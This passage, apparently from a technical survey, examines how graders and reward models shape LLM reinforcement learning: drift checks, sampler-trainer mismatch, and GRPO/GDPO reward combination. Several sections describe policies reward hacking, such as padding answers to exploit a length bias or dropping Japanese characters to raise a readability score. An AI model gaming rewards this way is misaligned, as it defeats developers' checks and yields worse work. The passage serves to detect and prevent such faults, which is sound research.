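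Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that an accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly. One possible reason is that accuracy measures how often the better response scores higher, but not by how much. Suppose one reward model scores every better response 0.51 and every worse one 0.50, while another scores them 0.8 and 0.3 but reverses the scores for one pair in ten. The first is more accurate, at 100% against 90%. But if the optimiser uses raw differences in reward, the second pushes the policy toward better responses 40 times as hard on average, and the first model's signal may be too weak to overcome the penalty for drifting from the reference model. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would restore the first model's influence, but it would also magnify any noise in those small differences.

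The wider evidence suggests that offline accuracy can rule out bad graders but cannot rank good ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In other studies, a far more accurate verifier added only 0.8 points, and a checklist-based judge trained better policies than reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

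### Training small policies against degraded graders

Breck and colleagues suggest measuring the link between offline and online metrics by deliberately degrading a model and running a small A/B test. A team can adapt this to graders:

1. Choose a small policy and a task with a trusted check that is too slow or expensive for full training, such as expert labels or a very thorough test suite.
2. Make several degraded copies of the grader. One might flip 5% of its verdicts at random, and another might accept a particular phrase often enough to be wrong equally often.
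3. Measure every copy on the same labelled rollouts.
4. Train the same starting policy against each copy, with several random seeds.
5. Score the trained policies with the trusted check, and see whether the offline results put the graders in the same order.

The two copies of the grader in step 2 have the same accuracy. If the policies trained with them differ greatly, accuracy is the wrong offline metric for this grader, and the team needs one that detects exploitable errors, such as how often the grader accepts adversarial answers.

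A large laboratory could run this experiment, though it takes a fair amount of compute. Each run by Plesner and colleagues took about 64 H100 GPU-hours, so five graders with three seeds each would take about 960.

A small policy may be too weak to find a fault that a larger one would exploit, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. Huang and colleagues' small verifier, before fine-tuning, accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, yet their policy never exploited this. They suspect the policy was not capable enough.

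### Why graders that pass can fail together

Graders that each pass a test on their own may still make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading LLM judges made such similar errors that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Even if every judge met a limit on its own error rate, such a panel would be far less reliable than nine independent judges.

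One reward can also make another grader's rare fault common. Suppose a correctness verifier wrongly accepts any answer in a code block, and one in a thousand of the policy's incorrect rollouts has such an answer. The fault adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, so the verifier passes its test. It might well pass a trial with a small policy too, because in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rare triggers that went with wrong answers tended to disappear during training. Suppose also that a clarity judge gives higher scores to calculations written as code, and passes its own test because code often is clearer. If its reward leads the policy to put answers in code blocks in 60% of rollouts, the verifier will accept at least 60% of wrong answers, unless wrong answers are in code blocks less often than correct ones. The separate tests miss this problem because they don't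 include the responses that the two rewards produce together.

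## Checking the distribution of rollouts and grader inputs

Tests run before training can't cover responses the policy hasn't yet learned to produce. Production teams face a milder version of this problem when new data arrive, and they handle it with data validation. Zinkevich and colleagues argue that a team should treat its data as a production asset on a par with the algorithm. In a reward stack, the data to validate are the rollouts and the exact inputs that reach the graders.

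### How data validation works

TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library, computes summary statistics for each feature, such as how often it is missing and how its values are distributed. From these it drafts a schema, which lists the expected features, their types and their permitted values. A person should review the draft, since the library infers it from a single dataset. The library then compares each new dataset with the schema and reports anomalies. In the documentation's example, the value "Prcard" raises an alert because it is not on the list of permitted payment types. The team either fixes the data or adds the value to the schema.

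A dataset can satisfy the schema and still differ greatly from earlier ones, so the library also compares datasets with each other. A skew comparison checks the training data against the data the released model receives. A drift comparison checks data from one period, such as a day, against data from the next. For categorical features, the usual measure is the L-infinity distance, the largest difference in any category's share. In the same example, the share of cash payments differs by 0.044 between the training and serving data. The threshold is 0.01, so the library raises an alert. For numerical features, the library uses an approximate Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two whole distributions and is zero when they are identical.

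The right threshold depends on the application, and TensorFlow describes finding it through repeated adjustment, using domain knowledge and experiments. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* documents a default of 0.3 for categorical features, 30 times the value in the payment example. A threshold of 0.01 would be far too low for small batches. If half of a policy's responses are short, the share of short responses in two samples of 1,000 independent responses from the unchanged policy will differ by more than 0.01 about two-thirds of the time. Significance tests, by contrast, can be too sensitive when samples are large. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* notes that the chi-squared statistic depends on sample size, so with 100,000 rollouts in each sample, even a harmless shift of one percentage point will look significant.

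False alarms matter because people stop investigating alarms when too many are false. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method whose precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, was 2.1 times that of an earlier baseline in a case study at a large technology company.

### Conditions that hold under any policy

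Drift alarms are designed for data that should stay roughly the same, but rollouts should change during training. A team therefore needs to separate conditions that must hold under any policy from quantities that training should change. The conditions can have strict limits that stay valid for the whole run.

| Condition | Check | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The fixed text around each response matches the recorded template | The judge receives its instructions twice |
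| Encoding | The trainer receives the token numbers that the sampler produced | Converting text back to tokens splits a word differently |
| Truncation | The grader receives the whole response | The judge's length limit cuts off the final answer |
| Required fields | Every maths prompt has a reference answer | An empty reference answer matches an empty response |
| Timeouts | The grader returns a score in time | A busy machine delays a unit test, and the code records 0 |

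Some conditions apply only to certain prompts. The TensorFlow library handles this with environments, which let a feature be required in one setting and absent in another. A team could define one environment for maths prompts, which need a reference answer, and another for general prompts, which do not.

A truncation check needs to distinguish rollouts that hit the policy's own length limit from rollouts that are cut off when passed to the grader. The first kind can legitimately become more common as the policy learns to reason at length, but the grader should still receive everything the policy wrote. If a judge can read only 8,000 tokens and the policy writes 9,000, the judge will mark the explanation as incomplete. The policy will then learn to write less, even though no reward explicitly depends on length.

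Timeouts can do damage even when they are rare. If eight rollouts for a prompt are all correct, but the verifier times out on one and the code records a reward of 0, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38 each. If 0.5% of calls time out independently, this happens in about 4% of such groups. It is better to rerun the verifier on another machine than to discard the affected rollouts, because long programs are more likely to time out and discarding them would leave too few in the training batch.

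### Quantities that training should move

Before a run starts, a team can write down the range it expects for response length, vocabulary, tool use and pass rate (the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts). It might expect the average response to grow from 400 tokens to between 600 and 900 by step 500, and tool calls to appear in 20% to 50% of maths rollouts. The team then investigates any value outside its range, including one that was expected to change but did not.

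Vocabulary needs a different measure, because the L-infinity distance depends mostly on common words. If a word's frequency triples from one to three per 100,000 words, its share changes by only 0.00002. Ranking words by the ratio of their new frequency to their old one, leaving out those with only a few occurrences, would put that word near the top. OpenAI might have noticed "goblin" sooner with such a ranking, though someone would still have had to find the word suspicious.

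### One alarm with two explanations

Suppose a team sorts responses into three length bins and compares the current rollouts with a reference sample. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

| Response length | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
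| Under 500 tokens | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 500 to 1,500 tokens | 30% | 30% | 0.00 |
| Over 1,500 tokens | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |

The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.24, and the largest difference in any bin is 0.20. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI under 0.1 is minor and one over 0.25 is serious, so this one is just short of serious. The difference of 0.20 is 20 times the threshold in the payment example but would not trigger an alert at Google Cloud's default threshold.

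The policy may have learned either to solve harder problems, which take more steps to explain, or to pad every answer because the reward model scores long answers higher. Both behaviors could produce exactly the same three shares, so no statistic computed from the shares can distinguish them, whatever the threshold.

The easiest way to narrow this down is to rescore a probe set of stored responses. If their scores have changed, the grader has changed, and the policy may be adapting to it. If the scores are the same, the team can add irrelevant padding to the responses and score them again. Higher scores would show that the grader has a length bias, but not that the policy has exploited it.

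The team can then run the starting policy and the current one on the same prompts. This rules out a change in the mix of prompts as the cause of the extra length and shows which prompts now get longer answers. A policy that has learned to solve harder problems should write longer answers mainly to prompts it used to fail, while one that exploits a length bias will also write longer answers to easy prompts.

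Finally, people can label rollouts from the slice that grew, in this case responses over 1,500 tokens. Annotators may themselves prefer long answers, so it is better to ask whether the solution needs the extra text than whether they like the response. With invented numbers, the results for the two policies might look like this:

| Measurement | Solves harder problems | Exploits a length bias |
|---|---|---|
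| Score change on stored responses | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Score change after adding padding | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Average length on prompts it already solved | 400 to 430 tokens | 400 to 950 tokens |
| Correct answers on prompts it seldom solved | 10% to 45% | 10% to 11% |
| Long responses that need their length | 81 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

Results will often be mixed, since a policy can solve harder problems and also pad its answers to easy ones, so the team should report these figures by problem difficulty.

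Comparing long and short responses across different prompts would be misleading. Suppose long responses are correct more often than short ones on both easy prompts (92% against 90%) and hard prompts (45% against 20%). If 80% of the short responses answer easy prompts and 80% of the long ones answer hard prompts, the short ones will be correct 76% of the time overall and the long ones only 54%. Long responses would look worse overall, even though they are correct more often at both levels of difficulty.

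### Choosing what to compare with

The alarm also depends on the reference sample. Teams usually have three candidates, and each can conceal a different fault.

| Reference | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | The total change since training began | A new fault, once the expected change is already large |
| Recent window | Sudden changes, such as a new judge version | Slow drift |
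| Earlier healthy run | Departures from the usual course of training | Faults that both runs share |

If the shift in the example took place evenly over 40 windows, the share of short responses would fall by half a percentage point per window. Each comparison with the previous window would give a distance of 0.005, less than the strictest threshold given above. Comparing with the starting policy would reveal the full shift, but an alarm based on that comparison would probably stay on all the time after a few hundred steps.

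An earlier run used as a reference may have problems that no one has noticed. GPT-5.4 already had the goblin habit, so a team that used it as the reference for GPT-5.5 could have treated many of the goblins as normal. Using all three references takes little extra work because the team can compute them from the same stored statistics.

### Grader accuracy on newer rollouts

The shift to long responses also gives reason to doubt the reward model's scores if few responses in its preference data exceed 1,500 tokens. To find unfamiliar responses of any kind, a team can convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measure its distance from the nearest response in the preference data. A large distance means the reward model has to extrapolate, but its score may still be right.

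Disagreement between reward models is another warning sign. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once they are used in training. Combining several models reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models shared some errors. Growing disagreement is therefore a good reason to collect labels, though they are still worth collecting when the models agree.

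Measuring a grader's accuracy on current rollouts requires fresh human labels. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, found that reward model accuracy dropped on unfamiliar prompts and dropped further on unfamiliar responses. Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on a new policy's outputs, so Meta collected new preferences on its latest chat model before each round of tuning. One early check is not enough, because a grader can fail late in training, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did.

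A reward model's accuracy can fall even if it has become no worse at recognising quality, because training can make rollouts more alike and similar responses are harder to rank. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on about 81% of pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only about 55% where the difference was negligible. A team can check for this by having two people label each pair. If the annotators' agreement with each other has fallen as much as the reward model's agreement with them, the pairs have probably become harder.

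The team also needs enough labels. With 1,000 pairs from the old policy and 1,000 from the new one, the difference between two accuracies near 72% has a standard error of about two points, so the team could detect a five-point drop but not a two-point drop.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Training-serving skew also has a counterpart in post-training. One program, the sampler, generates the rollouts, and another, the trainer, computes the updates. Both load the same model, so their probabilities for each token should match, but in practice they don't.

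Rounding is one reason. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and in low-precision arithmetic the order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 makes 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) makes 2. Another reason is stale weights. To keep hardware busy, many systems let the sampler continue with an old copy of the policy while the trainer updates the current one.

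The difference is usually small, but it is large for a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences in log-probability of up to about 1.0, which means that one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the largest differences become much larger when the two programs use different subnetworks.

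The zero-mismatch study tested whether these differences matter by building VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used sampler. The vLLM run improved until step 280, but then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. Because only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run.

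Training can remain stable without correcting for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model of the same size for 800 steps with mild quantisation, which stores the sampler's numbers at lower precision, and uncorrected training remained stable. They had trouble finding realistic settings where the best corrections differed measurably within a few GPU-hours, and they attribute this to the damage building up slowly.

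They explain the damage with a thought experiment. If every response earns a reward of 1, the policy has nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. Suppose the trainer gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives them 0.52 and 0.48. The update pushes the first token up with a strength of 0.5 whenever it appears, and down by the same amount whenever the other one does. The average is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the trainer moves toward the sampler's preference for no good reason. The sampler then copies the trainer's new weights, adds its own bias again, and the error compounds. In general,

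average update = average reward × average score + covariance of reward and score

where the score is the direction that makes the sampled token more probable. Marek and Ryabinin call the part before the plus sign drift. Only the covariance carries information about which tokens led to a higher reward. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean does not remove the drift, because partway through a response the expected advantage is usually not zero. A response that already contains a mistake, for example, is likely to end with a below-average score.

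#### Corrections for the mismatch

One approach is to make the two programs' outputs match. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. After 1, the next number BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, whereas in the older FP16 format it is about 1.00098. They report that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch and makes training more stable. Marek and Ryabinin agree that it helps greatly but say that some mismatch remains. Numerical precision also features in ScaleRL, a large set of ablations covered later. However, a better number format does not fix stale weights, and making the programs match exactly, as VeXact does, slows sampling.

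The alternative is to correct the updates with importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. A token with a probability of 0.10 in the trainer and 0.05 in the sampler counts double. Because a few rare tokens can have very large ratios, developers usually cap them, which reintroduces some of the bias. Yu and colleagues make the cap stricter for tokens the model is confident about, where even a large mismatch barely changes the ratio. Their method had the highest average score across five maths benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

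Marek and Ryabinin instead use score centring, which subtracts the average score under the sampler (0.02 in the example) from every update to cancel the drift. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles and found that the best correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. The model's test accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% after training without a quantised or stale sampler.

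| Correction | Accuracy with a quantised sampler | Accuracy with a stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

These runs lasted only 40 steps and the test had 64 problems, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two columns is too large to dismiss. Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, while the error from stale weights grows with every update.

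Li and colleagues also offer a usable warning sign for stale weights. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted samples a set of weighted ones is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 990 samples have an importance weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 20, the effective sample size is only about 284. In one study's run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the number of samples. The study's own method copies the model's current weights to the sampler at that point.

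#### What to log

A team should store both the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for every sampled token and watch the largest differences as well as the average. In one GRPO run in the zero-mismatch study, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps while the standard estimates of KL divergence stayed nearly flat. Those estimates compared two versions of the trainer's policy and did not use the sampler's probabilities. Examining tokens with positive and negative advantages separately revealed a systematic bias. Verma suggests checking any change that speeds up sampling by measuring the KL divergence from rollouts in the original BF16 format.

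These checks should come before investigating the rewards, because a collapse caused by rounding can look like reward hacking or a conflict between two signals. The rewards may also affect the mismatch by changing the length of responses. If each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error for a whole response has a standard deviation of 0.32 at 1,000 tokens and 0.89 at 8,000. A reward that encourages long reasoning could therefore destabilise a run that was stable without it, even if its scores are all correct.

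### Relations between reward signals

Checks on separate signals can miss a change in how two signals relate. Suppose a team records whether each rollout is correct and whether the judge considers it clear:

| Rollouts | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 40% | 10% |
| Correct but unclear | 10% | 40% |
| Clear but wrong | 10% | 40% |
| Neither | 40% | 10% |

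At both times, half of the rollouts are correct and half are clear, so a drift check on either signal alone would show no change. But the joint distribution has changed by 0.30 in every row, and the correlation between the signals has gone from +0.6 to −0.6, so rewards that used to favour the same rollouts now favour different ones. A team can find this change without new tools, because the TensorFlow library can compute statistics for every pair of features.

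For GRPO, the correlation between the two signals within each group matters most, so the team should subtract each prompt's average from both signals before computing it. Otherwise, hard prompts, whose answers tend to be both wrong and unclear, can make the correlation across the batch positive even if the two signals conflict within every group.

Checking every pair also produces more false alarms. If each of the 66 pairs in a 12-signal stack has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about half the rounds of checking will produce at least one. The team could watch the most heavily weighted pairs closely and require a change in the others to persist over several windows before raising an alarm.

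A changed correlation suggests an interaction between the rewards but does not establish one. Training might have moved on to problems whose correct solutions are hard to explain, or the clarity reward might have taught the policy to write fluent but wrong answers. The probe sets, same-prompt comparisons and labels that separate the two explanations of the length alarm can also help separate these. To confirm an interaction, the team still has to train without one of the rewards.

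## Checking how the rewards are combined

Retraining without one of the rewards takes a lot of compute, but a team can detect some interactions between rewards before doing so. These interactions come from the arithmetic that combines several scores into one advantage, so the team can compute them from rollouts it has already scored, if it logged each signal and not just the total.

The interaction formula can be applied to advantages as well as to trained models. In the earlier example, the flattering response's advantage turned positive only when both changes were made to the stack, and the formula gives an interaction of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

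### Effective influence

A signal's weight does not determine how much it affects the advantage. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a signal matters only to the extent that its weighted scores vary within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each signal correlates with the GRPO advantage. For uncorrelated signals, the result is

correlation with the advantage = standard deviation of the weighted signal / standard deviation of the total

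When reward signals are uncorrelated, a signal's share of the total reward's variance is its squared standard deviation divided by that variance. Suppose uncorrelated signals A and B have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The variance of their sum is 1 + 0.01, so B contributes about 1%.

In the train example, the weights are 1 for correctness, 0.5 for clarity and 0.2 for format. Clarity and format contribute equally to the variance of the combined reward, although clarity's weight is two and a half times as large. The judge's clarity scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2, against 0.5 for the format scores, so both weighted signals have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each contributes 3.7% of the variance, and correctness contributes the other 92.6%. A judge that seldom uses the ends of its scale has less influence on the combined reward than its weight suggests.

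For correlated signals, a signal's share is its covariance with the total, divided by the total's variance. The shares sum to 100%, but individual shares can be negative. A negative share means that rollouts that do well on the signal tend to have below-average advantages.

Suppose we add a third signal, C, which also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. GRPO previously multiplied A by 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, and now multiplies it by 1/√2.01, or about 0.705. A one-point lead on A therefore adds 29% less to the advantage, even though A's weight hasn't changed. B shrinks in the same proportion, so A loses strength only relative to C and to anything outside the reward, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, A keeps its full coefficient and loses strength only relative to C.

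A new reward could weaken a restraining signal in this way. The example shows a possible mechanism. It does not reconstruct the GPT-4o update or an incident at any other laboratory, because the scores behind those are not public.

Ichihara and colleagues also show a high-variance signal dominating a real training run. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A judge not used in training preferred its translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately. The other two models still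 improved under GRPO, but less than with separate normalisation.

Each reward's influence also changes during a run. *SAW* (2026) tracked a tool-calling run in which the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing. A team should therefore recompute the shares regularly.

### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, in January 2026. They start from a small example with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1:

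| Total rewards of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |

The values are 0.7071 rather than 1 because the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.

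GDPO normalises each reward within the group and takes a weighted sum of the results. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without this last step.

Normalising each reward separately distinguishes only the middle row, where the second rollout scores higher on both rewards. The other two rows still have the same advantages, which is reasonable because their rollouts differ on only one reward. The paper also claims that GDPO finds a difference among three rollouts that each total 1, where the first two satisfy one reward and the third satisfies the other. But under the paper's own formula, if the weights are equal, each rollout's two advantages cancel exactly.

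With two rollouts, GRPO still gives the right one the higher advantage, and the collapse affects only the prompt's weight relative to others. In larger groups, the collapse can hide real differences between rollouts, as it did for C and D in the train example. Normalising each reward separately, then combining them with the same weights and rescaling to the same spread, gives C −1.14 and D −0.62 instead of −0.96 each. It also raises clarity's share of the variance from 3.7% to 19.4%, while format's stays near 3%.

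Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and coding. Some of their results:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME (competition maths), DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% |
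| | Responses over the length limit | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. The maths experiment rewarded the model for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, the model scored 29.8% on AIME and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses. Compared with that baseline, GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas GRPO lost nearly seven points. GRPO was slightly ahead of GDPO on a few of the other maths benchmarks for larger models.

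The collapse of advantages may not be the whole explanation. In the tool-calling task, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so with equal weights correctness can change the total more than format can. GDPO removes both this difference in scale and the collapse, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, yet the model trained that way produced the correct format 0% of the time.

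The coding experiment rewarded models for passing tests and for writing short, correct programs. Under GDPO, adding a third reward for code that runs without errors lowered the test pass rate on all four benchmarks. On Codeforces, it fell from 71.2% to 69.4%. Under GRPO, the same addition raised the pass rate on three of the four, including Codeforces, where it rose from 68.1% to 69.5%. Differences this small may be noise. If they are real, whether a reward appears to help depends on how the code combines it with the others.

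### When a lower weight changes nothing

In the maths runs, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under either method, and its correctness dropped at first. To counter this, Liu and colleagues tried giving length a lower weight with DeepSeek-R1-7B, but only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 percentage points under GDPO.

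For GRPO, part of the reason may be that it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct, but one has the wrong format. Only the format reward varies within the group. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.2 shrinks both that rollout's distance from the mean and the standard deviation to a fifth, so its advantage stays at −2.65. The weight has no effect in any group where only one reward varies. If 90% of rollouts are correct and 99% have the right format, independently, about 3% of groups will have eight correct rollouts and exactly one format error.

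This cannot explain the GDPO runs, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising. In those runs, the difference in difficulty probably mattered more, because a policy can learn to stop early much faster than it can learn mathematics.

Liu and colleagues gated the length reward so that only correct responses could earn it, which worked better than lowering its weight. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight steadily relaxed the length limit, as intended.

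Logged scores can be used to measure how a gate changes the advantages. Suppose half of all rollouts are correct and half are short, independently, and both rewards have a weight of 1. Without a gate, correctness and shortness each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With the gate, the correlation is 0.90 for correctness and 0.30 for shortness. The gate also stops short responses from gaining an advantage in groups with no correct answer.

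Besides passing on the verifier's errors, the gate leaves the policy without feedback on length for problems it cannot solve.

### Independent tests of separate normalisation

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO on four benchmarks were within 0.2 points of each other at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. The comparison is useful because neither method was the researchers' own. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report an average gain of 2% on questions about images. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model held its peak accuracy when the code normalised each reward separately, but peaked early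 and declined without separate normalisation.

Verma's search agent had five reward signals: answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. He tried four times to normalise signals separately, but none of these attempts beat a version that gated behaviour on correctness and summed the rest. One attempt became unstable, another ran out of memory at around step 213, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250. Like Liu and colleagues, Verma calls his method GDPO, but he was not replicating their work. He states that the method is his own, and his description of it has no batch-wide normalisation.

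He blames correlated signals, whose separate advantages contradicted each other, and adds that the gate had already solved the problem. But correlated signals cancel after normalisation only when the correlation is negative, as it can be between a reward for good answers and a penalty on the searches that produce them. Positively correlated signals reinforce each other. Dilution could also be responsible. With five uncorrelated signals of equal weight, each has a correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the combined advantage, so accuracy no longer dominates. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the scores and repeated runs.

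*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* objects more generally that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, because it adds up the advantages before the update and lets conflicting preferences interfere in the gradient.

### How negative covariance enlarges small differences

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on how the signals vary together:

variance of (A + B) = variance of A + variance of B + 2 × covariance of A and B

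When two signals conflict, their covariance is negative and the denominator shrinks. In this invented group, high-quality responses tend to be long:

| Rollout | Quality | Brevity | Total | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | +0.58 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1.73 | −0.13 |

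The two signals have standard deviations of about 0.32 and 0.29, but their total has a standard deviation of only 0.04. Dividing by the total's standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 in reward into a gap of 2.3 between advantages. If rollout 4 had scored 0.9 for brevity, all four rollouts would have tied, with advantages of zero. Ordinary noise in a judge's scores could produce either outcome. If each signal is normalised separately before summing, the sums stay near zero, and they remain small after batch-wide normalisation unless most other groups have the same conflict between signals.

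Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful in principle because it adapts the update size to the relationship between rewards, but they object that large-scale rewards dominate it. In their example, one reward accounts for 91.1% of the variance although it is nearly uncorrelated with the other two, which have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. Their method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlation coefficients. At 7 billion parameters, it averaged 51.5 on the coding benchmarks, against 47.3 for GRPO. The method does not change the numerator, so the reward with the largest spread still has the most influence on which rollouts rank highest within a group.

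Separate normalisation has a different weakness, because it gives rare failures large negative advantages. If 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format, the remaining one gets a format advantage of −3.87, even though the policy has almost mastered the format. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its batch average approaches the maximum. In the simplest setting, the weight is multiplied by the fraction of the reward still unearned. With averages of 0.95 for format and 0.40 for correctness, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.60. A rollout with weighted advantages of +1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness then goes from a sum of +1.0 to about −0.23, so the update discourages it instead of encouraging it.

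This method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 maths comparisons, though most of the comparisons were based on single training runs. It assumes that the policy can still increase any reward that is below its maximum. If a reward stays low because its grader is faulty, the method keeps that reward's weight high.

### Constraints and separate stages

Developers may not want to trade some requirements against other rewards. One way to enforce such limits is to penalise violations and raise the penalty's multiplier until violations become rare enough. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the code sums the rewards before normalising them, changing the multiplier also changes the weight on the main reward. For example, suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 1 and half of the rollouts break the rule. If violations are unrelated to the main reward,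 raising the multiplier from 1 to 4 cuts the main reward's coefficient from 0.89 to 0.45. The paper avoids this by normalising each term before summing.

A veto is stricter. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients. If a safety judge finds a violation, the code replaces the conversation's other advantages with a fixed penalty. A safe but poor conversation can score as low as −1 on each of five measures, so the penalty must exceed 5 to place every violation below every safe conversation.

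Developers can also keep signals apart by training on one domain after another. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes successive stages for human preferences, instruction following, maths, code and software engineering, and argues that this approach resists catastrophic forgetting, the loss of skills learned earlier. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), still uses successive stages but adds reinforcement learning on several domains together, so it only partly separates them. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ combined maths and code verifiers with general reward models and rule-based verifiers in later stages.

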